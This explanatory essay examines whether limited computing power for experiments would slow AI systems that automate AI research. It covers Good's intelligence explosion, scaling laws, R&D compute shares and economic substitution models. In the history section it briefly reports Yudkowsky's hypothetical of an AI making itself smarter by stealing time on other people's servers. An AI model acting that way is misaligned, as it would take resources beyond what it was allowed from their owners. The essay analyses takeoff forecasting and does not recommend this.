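# Compute-bottlenecked takeoff: why a limited supply of experiments may slow AI that improves AI

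## What the argument says and where it came from

The compute-bottleneck argument is an objection to the forecast that AI will speed up its own development. According to the forecast, AI systems that can do AI research will build better AI systems, which will do the research better still, and progress will keep getting faster, perhaps without any more computer chips. The objection is that AI research advances through experiments, experiments use computing power, and more or smarter researchers cannot make up for experiments nobody has the chips to run. "Compute" means computing power, both the chips a developer has and the calculations they perform. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI would move from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A compute-bottlenecked takeoff is one whose speed depends mainly on chips.

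An early form of the loop already exists. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI assistance accounts for most of a recent speed-up at the developer Anthropic (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The dispute is over how far the loop can go.

### How developers make a language model

Developing a language model starts with ideas for improving it, such as a change to the network's structure or a new way of choosing the text it learns from. To test a change, researchers train one model with it and one without it, usually much smaller than the final model, and compare them. The changes that help go into a final training run. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) divides this run into two phases. In pretraining, which can occupy large data centres for several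 months, the model learns to predict text and gains most of its abilities. Fine-tuning then prepares the model for a role or improves particular skills. It is shorter than pretraining, but has been growing longer and more important. After training, the developer sells access to the model and also uses it to work on the next one.

This process uses compute in three ways. Experiment compute is used for trial runs, training compute for producing the model that people will use, and inference compute for running finished models, including any that do research. All three draw on the same chips, so time a chip spends on one is unavailable for the others. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that a developer with enough compute to train such a model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.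 If those copies could do research, the supply of cognitive labour (the thinking, coding and planning that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it) would jump as soon as training ended.

AI progress comes both from more and better chips and from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let the same compute produce a more capable model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months on average.

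Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year and that the efficiency of pretraining has grown about threefold a year. At fourfold and threefold growth, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If the supply of chips froze, only the threefold gain would remain. The dispute is over whether that gain would then rise because AI systems were doing the research, or fall because the experiments behind it had stopped growing.

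Many forecasters compare finished models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues find a slope across models equivalent to about 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute, so the gap between those two models is slightly larger than the gain associated with a tenfold increase.

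### From Good's machine to software on fixed chips

In a December 1958 lecture at IBM, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described a runaway loop of machine improvement. He said that once someone had built a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. In the printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about twenty years away, give or take a factor of one and a half. He also touched on a question that bears on the present dispute, which is how many experiments thought can replace. Discussing the perceptron, an early neural network, he observed that relying entirely on simulation experiments could require a very large number of them, and that correct theory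 would reduce the work considerably.

Good's better-known statement came in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

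Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Each machine may well be able to design a better one while the improvements get smaller or take longer. His conclusion needs what the philosopher David Chalmers later named the "proportionality thesis," the assumption that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Cunningham and colleagues make a related point against Good, that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

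Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for the process and may have coined it. From late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it at length, Robin Hanson being an economist who doubted that one AI system could race ahead of everybody else. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the possible outcomes to a nuclear pile, where everything depends on how many new neutrons each neutron sets off:

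- In a "fizzle", reinvested intelligence brings ever smaller returns and the process dies down.
- In "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, but any one system contributes only a sliver of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. Even here growth would be startling by ordinary standards, since Hanson had predicted that the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year.
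- In an "explosion", an AI system quickly makes itself far more intelligent by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's servers, "without the need to build new chip factories first".

That last condition is where hardware enters the story. Chip factories are slow to build, and for many sceptics this was reason enough to expect a slow takeoff. Eth and Davidson met the objection by giving hardware up altogether. They supposed that AI systems could do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips then stayed exactly as it was, and they asked whether progress could still accelerate through software alone. Software here covers nearly everything except the chips: network designs, training methods, data, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that lets a model use tools or work in a team with other models. Eth and Davidson's name for the result is a software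 intelligence explosion. (Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more strictly, for capabilities that would become infinite in finite time. Most of the debate concerns the looser idea of progress that keeps speeding up.)

The narrower claim doesn't depend on building more chip factories, but it faces another difficulty, which is that a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments anyone can run. Eth and Davidson listed this as one of two major obstacles, along with the months it takes to train each new model, and thought workarounds were plausible. Epoch AI pressed the objection harder in a blog post on whether inputs to AI research can replace one another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note devoted to the problem, appeared nine days after Eth and Davidson's report. It has perhaps the clearest short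 statement of the sceptic's case, although its author ends up unconvinced by it.

### The five premises

Forethought presents the argument as a conversation. The sceptic begins with "ML [machine learning] is empirical" and adds that nobody can work out in advance what will succeed. The argument has five premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

1. AI research needs experiments. However good an idea looks on paper, researchers learn whether it improves a model by training a model with it.

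2. Informative experiments must be large. A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one, so the tests that count are near-frontier experiments, whose size is a sizeable fraction of the largest training runs of the day. Forethought's example is an experiment that takes 1% of a laboratory's compute. A laboratory can run at most a hundred of those at once. Better algorithms do not change that number, because an experiment that has become cheap is no longer near the frontier.

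3. Cognitive labour is a poor substitute for experiments. Good researchers choose better tests, catch bugs before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early. The sceptic grants all of this but holds that the savings run out, and that past some point it makes no difference how many AI researchers are writing code for experiments that are waiting for chips. Economists have a formula for inputs that need each other in this way, which they call complements.

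4. Each further improvement takes more research than the last. Researchers find the easy gains first. Cunningham and colleagues point to the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

5. Compute grows slowly compared with AI labour. A developer can copy a trained model at will, and better algorithms make each copy cheaper to run or more capable, so the AI workforce can multiply on the chips already in place. New chips have to come out of a factory. In the software-only scenario this premise is true by stipulation, since the stock of chips does not grow at all. In the real world it is a claim about two growth rates.

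The argument depends on its second premise, that small experiments are not enough. If they were enough, every doubling of algorithmic efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, and the supposedly fixed supply of experiments would grow along with everything else. Someone who accepts that AI research is empirical but thinks small experiments are enough therefore has no reason yet to expect a bottleneck.

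### Three conclusions that people run together

Sceptics draw at least three different conclusions from these premises. The differences are easier to see with an imaginary laboratory that has enough chips to run 100 near-frontier experiments a month. Perfect planning, with no bugs or wasted runs, would make each experiment five times as useful as it is today.

The first conclusion is that fixed compute imposes a speed ceiling, a maximum pace of progress that holds however many researchers there are. In the imaginary laboratory, the ceiling is five times today's pace. A million more AI researchers, or far more intelligent ones, would bring the laboratory closer to that pace but never past it. This conclusion follows from the need for experiments, the limits of substitution and the shortage of new chips, and doesn't depend on premise 4. Without the need for large experiments, the ceiling would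 rise as algorithms improved.

The ceiling on the speed of progress may be high. If it were a hundred times today's pace, a laboratory working close to it would make a year's progress at today's rate in under four days. Someone could therefore be confident that a ceiling exists and still expect a takeoff far too fast for governments to follow.

The second conclusion is that progress on fixed compute will not keep speeding up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call such speeding up "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that the technology's growth rate rises as the technology improves, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. A ceiling on the pace of progress is not enough to establish this conclusion, because the pace might rise to the ceiling and stay there. Forethought's imaginary advocate of an explosion concedes that the pace has a maximum but asks why it could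 not remain very fast. The sceptic answers with premise 4.

An example with invented numbers shows why that answer is persuasive. If the laboratory's ceiling is the equivalent of 500 of today's experiments a month, and the first three doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 1,000, 1,200 and 1,440 experiments, then those doublings take 2 months, 2.4 months and about 2.9 months. If there is no bottleneck, so that research output depends only on the AI workforce, and that workforce doubles whenever efficiency does, the same doublings take 2 months, 1.2 months and about three weeks. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but the growing workforce can outpace that difficulty only when the supply of experiments doesn't limit it.

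A compute bottleneck could prevent acceleration from ever starting only if it limited progress from the moment AI systems took over the research. Acceleration could also fail to start without a bottleneck, because progress slows even with unlimited experiments if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. So showing that AI progress will not accelerate by itself does not show that compute is the reason.

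The third conclusion is that progress accelerates at first, but the acceleration ends early. This needs only a weaker form of premise 3, in which cognitive labour replaces experiments fairly well at first and badly later. Early on, AI researchers can improve badly designed tests, cut short runs that go on too long and work through ideas that nobody has had time to consider. These gains strengthen the feedback loop and speed up progress. Then labour outgrows the available experiments, and the pace of progress approaches the ceiling before falling as new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their models, where an acceleration that sustains itself today may not do so forever.

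Much then depends on how early compute would stop a software-only acceleration. In the passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI estimated that if researchers and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in American manufacturing, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. The Forethought note also holds that compute could well stop an acceleration, but only after "a few" orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement. On the ECI slope above, a tenfold gain is roughly the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. A thousandfold gain without any new chips would be three times that distance.

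## Why AI research needs experiments, and how large they must be

A shortage of chips would end a software-only acceleration sooner if AI research needs experiments and if the useful ones are large. These are the first two of the argument's five premises. The first is well supported for most kinds of improvement. The second is harder to judge because nearly all the evidence comes from a period when developers had more chips every year.

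### Why thinking does not replace trials

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle to progress. He argued that no machine, however clever, can work out how cells age by reasoning from published research alone, because someone has to run experiments and wait for the cells. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a related case against the intelligence explosion in 2017. Science already improves itself, he argued, because discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. In his view, it has not exploded because whenever one part of such a system speeds up, another part becomes the bottleneck.

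Cells grow at their own pace, but AI experiments run on computers, so Kelly's argument applies to AI research only if nobody can work out the result of a training run with less computation than the run itself takes. For most changes nobody can, because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, through a very long series of small corrections, and no theory is precise enough to predict which of two plausible designs will work better.

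Even when researchers know how much compute each improvement saves separately, multiplying those savings can give the wrong total. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute researchers save by moving from the LSTM to a modern transformer. The LSTM is an older network design that reads text one word at a time, and the transformer is the design behind today's language models. They tested the component changes separately in small models and multiplied the savings, which predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute. The combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold reduction. Improvements overlap and interfere with one another, and the researchers had to test all of them together to find out by how much.

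Some improvements need no such run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine took negligible compute to develop. Eight of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors knew in advance that the trained model would come out the same. The inventors still needed many chips for a short time to check that the method was faster. A clever enough AI system could presumably find more improvements of this kind with hardly any training runs. The first premise is therefore much stronger for changes to what a model learns than for changes to how fast the chips do the work.

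A trial also has to measure the right thing. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo 3 models, accepts that AI agents will do well at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test text. But he argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) that a model with better scores is often not the one that users find more productive, and that the best researchers are the ones who get many ideas to work together. If he is right, a test that uses little compute and measures one number can only partly show whether a change is useful, and finding out the rest requires trials on something close to the finished model.

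### From an idea to an adopted change

Suppose a team suspects that its next model would reason better if it were trained on more mathematics late in pretraining. Coming up with this idea takes almost no resources. But the extra mathematics must replace other text, and nobody knows how much to add or what the model will get worse at as a result.

The team trains a few dozen small models, each on a different blend of mathematics, computer code, web pages and books. It then fits a formula to the models' scores and uses it to predict the results of blends it never tried. The number of runs needed to fit the formula grows roughly in proportion to the number of kinds of text. To find out how small the models can be, the team must also train some bigger ones and look for the smallest size at which the ranking of the blends agrees with the ranking among the bigger models.

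The team then trains larger models, of perhaps a few billion parameters, on the most promising blends, and another on the old blend for comparison. It checks whether the gain in mathematics persists and whether coding or general knowledge has suffered. Some blends that did well in the small models do poorly at this size. Some runs crash or turn out to contain a bug, and the team repeats them. A blend that passes these tests must also work with everything else that has changed since the previous model, including the fine-tuning that comes afterwards, so the team trains a model with all the changes at once before using the blend in the final run.

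Fine-tuning goes through a similar cycle. According to the appendix on costs in a textbook published by Manning, developing a fine-tuning recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. The team behind Tülu 3, an open recipe, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models before producing its final model.

### Where the compute goes

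Company-wide spending shows the same pattern. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, using press reports of documents the company had shown investors. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on running models and $1 billion on research, with the research figure spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, doubled the research figure to $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for all research and development (R&D).

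Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The final runs cost about $500 million in total, so roughly 90% of the R&D compute money went to other things. The guess about accounting has little effect on this result. If Epoch AI had assumed one year, the final runs' share would have been about 12%, and with three years about 8%.

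Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs also took a minority of this spending, as they had at OpenAI, at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax's share was the highest of the three, but it depends heavily on an uncertain figure for one family of models, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% without it.

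In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the chip-hours that went into Olmo 3, a family of models that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI developed in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 82.2% of those chip-hours. Development covers searches for good settings, trials of data blends, failed runs, and "ablations", in which researchers remove one component to see what it contributes.

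| Developer | R&D compute | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

The Olmo 3 count also shows that some stages need much more trial and error than others. In pretraining, the team used a little over two chip-hours on development for each chip-hour of final runs. In the later stage where the team mixed specially chosen data, the ratio was 39 to one. In an earlier count for a simpler process, mostly pretraining, development was about half the total. Morrison and colleagues attribute Olmo 3's larger share to the added stages, each of which needs its own round of trials.

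These shares are good evidence that developers find experiments worth paying for, but weaker evidence of a bottleneck. The companies' totals include some work that is neither a final run nor an experiment, such as generating artificial training text and training models that nobody releases. Denain and Wu add that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, with idle time between runs and after failed jobs, so research's share of the calculations is probably lower than its share of the money. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these are shares of the compute budget, not of the whole research budget, which also covers salaries.

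A developer might use 90% of its R&D compute for experiments because every experiment is indispensable. It might also use that same share because chips are plentiful and researchers' time is short, so nobody screens out runs that would yield little information. In the second case, a large number of AI researchers could save much of the compute by doing that screening.

A developer with a fixed stock of chips cannot run many more experiments by reallocating compute. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024 and given the chips to its researchers, the researchers' compute would have grown by about a ninth. If it had also stopped running models for customers, their compute would have grown by about half. To learn more than that from the same chips, a developer would need smaller or more informative experiments.

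$4.5 billion buys about 900 experiments if each costs a hundredth as much as the year's final runs, or 90,000 if a ten-thousandth is enough. The number of useful experiments therefore depends heavily on whether small runs predict the results of large ones.

### How researchers extrapolate from small runs

The main tool for this is the scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to a series of training runs to describe how a model's error falls as its training compute grows. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. A common form is

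L(C) = E + a × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and a and α are constants from the fit. On logarithmic axes the distance from the floor, L − E, falls in a straight line as C grows. A researcher can therefore train several cheap models, draw the line, and read off the loss to expect from a model a thousand times as expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent α of 0.093 for a modern transformer. At that value, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining distance to the floor.

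To compare two methods, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. Suppose the distance from the floor is a × C^(−α) under the old method and b × C^(−β) under the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain over an old-method run of size C:

G(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size, so one small trial measures it for all models. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, and a single small trial understates it. But trials at several small sizes can still reveal the steeper line. A method can therefore help mainly at large scale and still be recognisable at small scale, which matters for the second premise.

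Extrapolating from small experiments can go wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and his team used scaling laws to decide how to divide a growing compute budget between a bigger model and more text, and they put too much into the bigger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann's team at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model the team trained. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction reduced the compute needed at the scale of 2023 by a factor of 3.7. The correction made little difference within the range of sizes that Kaplan's team had tested.

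A sceptic can fairly say that this mistake was expensive and did no visible harm in small models. Hoffmann's team needed a great deal of compute to correct it, about 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) by Barnett's estimate. But later work cited by Gundlach and colleagues traced the error partly to avoidable faults in the small runs. Kaplan's team had left out of its parameter count the parameters that turn words into numbers, which make up much of a small model. It had also used a start-up phase of fixed length, which takes up too much of a short run. More careful researchers might have noticed both faults without training anything larger.

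### Innovations that pay off at scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, makes the historical case for large experiments. It draws on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a study by Josephson's group at the University of Chicago that divides innovations into two classes. "Compute-independent" innovations help about equally at every model size. "Compute-dependent" ones help large models a lot, but do little good in small models, or even some harm.

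Sanderson and colleagues estimated from published results that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few parts of the network, cut it by a factor of about 7. They classed both innovations as compute-dependent. They also trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, switching individual innovations on and off. Three compute-independent innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 in a model of roughly 165 million parameters. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. Josephson concluded that compute-dependent innovations accounted for "perhaps ~99%" of the historical gain.

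That figure is probably too high. Gains multiply, so comparing their logarithms is a fair way to divide the credit. If the group's highest estimates for the transformer (50), mixture-of-experts (7) and sparse attention (7), a third compute-dependent method, multiply in full, they account for about 86% of the total on this logarithmic scale, with the factor of 3.5 making up the rest. That is still a large majority, but the group classified the innovations partly by where developers had used them, and it ran its tests at sizes well below those where the large gains should appear.

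A stronger objection to the case for large experiments is that researchers may often first identify a compute-dependent innovation in small ones. Sanderson and colleagues accept this, and their labels describe only the scale at which an innovation helps most. If researchers often do make such discoveries in small experiments, a shortage of large ones need not prevent them.

Gundlach and colleagues measured scale-dependence more directly. Earlier researchers had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The early and modern transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the changes made to the transformer since 2017 gave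 a roughly constant gain as compute grew. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, increased with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

Extending those lines to the training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to Kaplan-type transformers. Multiplying this by 3.7 for Chinchilla scaling and 2.6 for all the other changes included gives about 3,360. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For a developer working at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all algorithmic progress might have amounted to a factor of only about 20.

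The factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation, because the runs of 2023 used about a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in the fits. A modest error in the LSTM's slope would change the factor considerably. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the gain when the gap between the slopes is shifted by 25% in either direction.

This result is also weak evidence that experiments must be large, because it comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The transformer was already well ahead at the easiest target, and the steeper slope was visible in runs that a university could afford. A laboratory restricted to models of that size would still have chosen the transformer. Small experiments could, however, miss a method that does worse than its rivals in small models and overtakes them in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise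 this as a possibility that their results leave open, and nobody knows how many such methods developers have missed.

Their study does give a different reason to expect slower progress on a fixed supply of chips. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from old innovations, which help more as training runs get bigger. They illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when measured against ordinary transformers. If a developer stopped adding chips, it would keep the full benefit of the innovations it already had, but that benefit would stop growing, and all further gains would have to come from new ideas. This would slow measured progress even if the developer could run as many experiments as it liked.

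### How much compute past innovations took

Barnett's catalogue gives a rough idea of how large the experiments behind successful ideas have been. For each innovation, he added up the training compute of all the models in the paper that introduced it. About half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Excluding the nine that took almost none, the proportion is roughly 40%.

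The transformer, the most valuable innovation in the catalogue, came out of experiments that were not near the compute frontier even in 2017. All the models in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP together. By Sanderson and colleagues' figures, an older translation system that performed about as well as the larger transformer had taken 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, thirty times as much as the whole paper. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed, a single modern data-centre chip could repeat all the paper's experiments in about three days at most.

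Later innovations took far more compute. Excluding those that needed almost none, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, over 1,500 times as much as the transformer. One of them was multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design from DeepSeek. Its experiments used 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, or between 3% and 10% of the compute for DeepSeek-V3's final run. Together, these experiments were near-frontier in scale, although the individual runs were smaller.

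Barnett's numbers could understate or overstate how much compute research needs. They leave out failed experiments, unpublished trials and later work that confirmed an idea in bigger models, so the true amount of compute used was higher. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, so they may have used much more compute than they needed. The catalogue also counts a minor adjustment the same as the transformer, and it omits whatever closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have not published. It shows that large experiments have become normal, but not whether they have become necessary.

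### Rarer large experiments, and no obvious slowdown

In the Forethought note, Tom Davidson disputes the claim that only near-frontier experiments count. He argues that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell a good deal. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

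Davidson gives no figures, but recent growth rates support his point. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, while training compute grows four- to fivefold. If both rates held for a decade, the number of record-sized training runs that the world's chips could support would fall by a factor of between 7 and 64.

Barnett's data also fit the reply. The compute behind successful innovations grew 2.5-fold a year, and even the top of his uncertainty range, about 3.4-fold, is below the growth rate of training runs. So the experiments that led to new methods shrank by roughly 40% a year relative to the big training runs of their time.

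Josephson answers that the meaning of "small" has changed. A leading laboratory may call an experiment on dozens or hundreds of chips small, but it uses far more compute than almost anyone had a few years ago. He thinks these mid-sized runs probably give researchers enough information to identify the innovations that work at scale. This claim is considerably weaker than the strict form of the second premise. The cluster that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5 could have run 400 to 1,000 experiments of 100 chips each at once, compared with the hundred experiments in Forethought's example.

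Davidson's reply has a weakness of its own, however. Large experiments became rarer during a period in which experiments as a whole almost certainly became much more plentiful. Nobody has published a series for experiment compute alone, but the totals around it grew very fast:

- By Epoch AI's estimate, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.
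- Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings, puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.
- According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

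These totals include compute used to serve customers, so compute for experiments may have grown more slowly. It would have stayed flat only if its share of the total had fallen sharply, but for the Olmo models, the share of compute spent on development rose.

The record of the past decade therefore counts against the idea that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments. Progress could still depend on the total supply of experiment compute, because that supply never stopped growing. The number of researchers was growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. It is also uncertain whether there was no slowdown. If bigger training runs raise the payoff from old innovations, as Gundlach and colleagues found, new ideas could have become scarcer for some time without this showing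 up in the usual estimates.

Successful experiments shrank relative to the largest runs, possibly because researchers became better at extrapolating. If so, they could keep getting better at it with no new chips. But the fraction may have fallen simply because the largest runs grew so fast, in which case it would stop falling on a fixed stock of chips. Barnett's data cannot separate these explanations. Which one is right also affects the statistical estimates of how far researchers can replace compute, because some of those estimates assume frontier-sized experiments.

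The closest thing to a test is a developer with fewer chips than its rivals. DeepSeek, which worked under American export controls, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that performed about as well or worse. This is impressive evidence of what good methods can do with limited hardware, but DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. Researchers elsewhere developed the other 12 through experiments on other people's chips. If a leading laboratory's compute stopped growing, it could borrow innovations in this way only while its rivals kept experimenting and publishing.

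## Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

DeepSeek partly made up for its shortage of chips with skill and other laboratories' results. The third premise of the compute-bottleneck argument is that skill can replace only a limited amount of compute. Both sides discuss this premise using a formula economists normally apply to factories.

### Complements and substitutes

A bakery with four ovens and one baker leaves its ovens empty for much of the day. A second baker raises output a lot, and a third raises it a little more by packing the ovens better and burning fewer loaves, but a fortieth adds almost nothing. Bakers and ovens are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Butter and margarine, by contrast, are substitutes, because a baker who runs out of butter can use margarine.

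The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how readily one input can replace another. If bakers' wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of ovens, and a bakery responds by using 7% more ovens per baker, its σ is 0.7. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At 0.7, the bakery uses fewer bakers per oven, but not by enough to offset their higher wages, so bakers take up a larger share of its costs.

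In AI research, chips correspond to the ovens and cognitive labour to the bakers. The sceptic assumes that σ for these two inputs is well below 1.

### The speed ceiling

A production function is a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The one in this dispute assumes that σ stays the same however lopsided the combination becomes, so economists call it the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The economists Growiec and Muck trace it to a 1961 paper by Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow. Applied to AI research, it is

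Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is compute, L is cognitive labour and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 10 would mean that software improves ten times as fast as it does now. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way of writing σ:

ρ = 1 − 1/σ

ρ is negative when σ is below 1. When σ equals 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. If a = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress ten times as fast, and another hundredfold increase multiplies it by ten again.

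To find the speed ceiling, hold compute at today's level by setting K = 1. The formula becomes

Y = [a + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as labour grows. At ρ = −0.4, for example, it is about 0.40 with ten times today's labour and 0.06 with a thousand times. As labour grows without limit, the term disappears and leaves

ceiling = a^(1/ρ)

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. No number of AI researchers could then push progress beyond 5.7 times today's pace. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

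The table shows how fast progress would be, as a multiple of today's pace, with different amounts of labour on today's chips, if a = 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
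| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | none |

In the row for ρ = −0.4, progress is about 2.4 times as fast with ten times the labour, 3.9 times as fast with a hundred times the labour, and 4.9 times as fast with a thousand times the labour. The bottleneck begins to slow progress long before the pace nears the ceiling. Today, 1% more labour would speed up progress by 0.5%. After a tenfold increase in labour, another 1% adds only 0.28%, and after a thousandfold increase only 0.06%. Whether progress can keep accelerating depends on how these shrinking gains compare with how quickly ideas get harder to find.

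The ceiling is also very sensitive to ρ when ρ is close to zero. Moving σ from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, and no economist can measure σ that precisely in any industry. With ten times the labour, however, every row from −0.5 to 0 gives a pace between 2.3 and 3.2, so a laboratory that had just made that increase would find it hard to tell from its own progress which row applied to it.

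The ceiling also depends on the weight a. At ρ = −0.4, it is 20 if a is 0.3, but only 2.4 if a is 0.7. A laboratory with a = 0.7 and ρ = −0.2 has a ceiling of about 6, almost the same as one with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, even though the first laboratory can substitute researchers for experiments much more easily.

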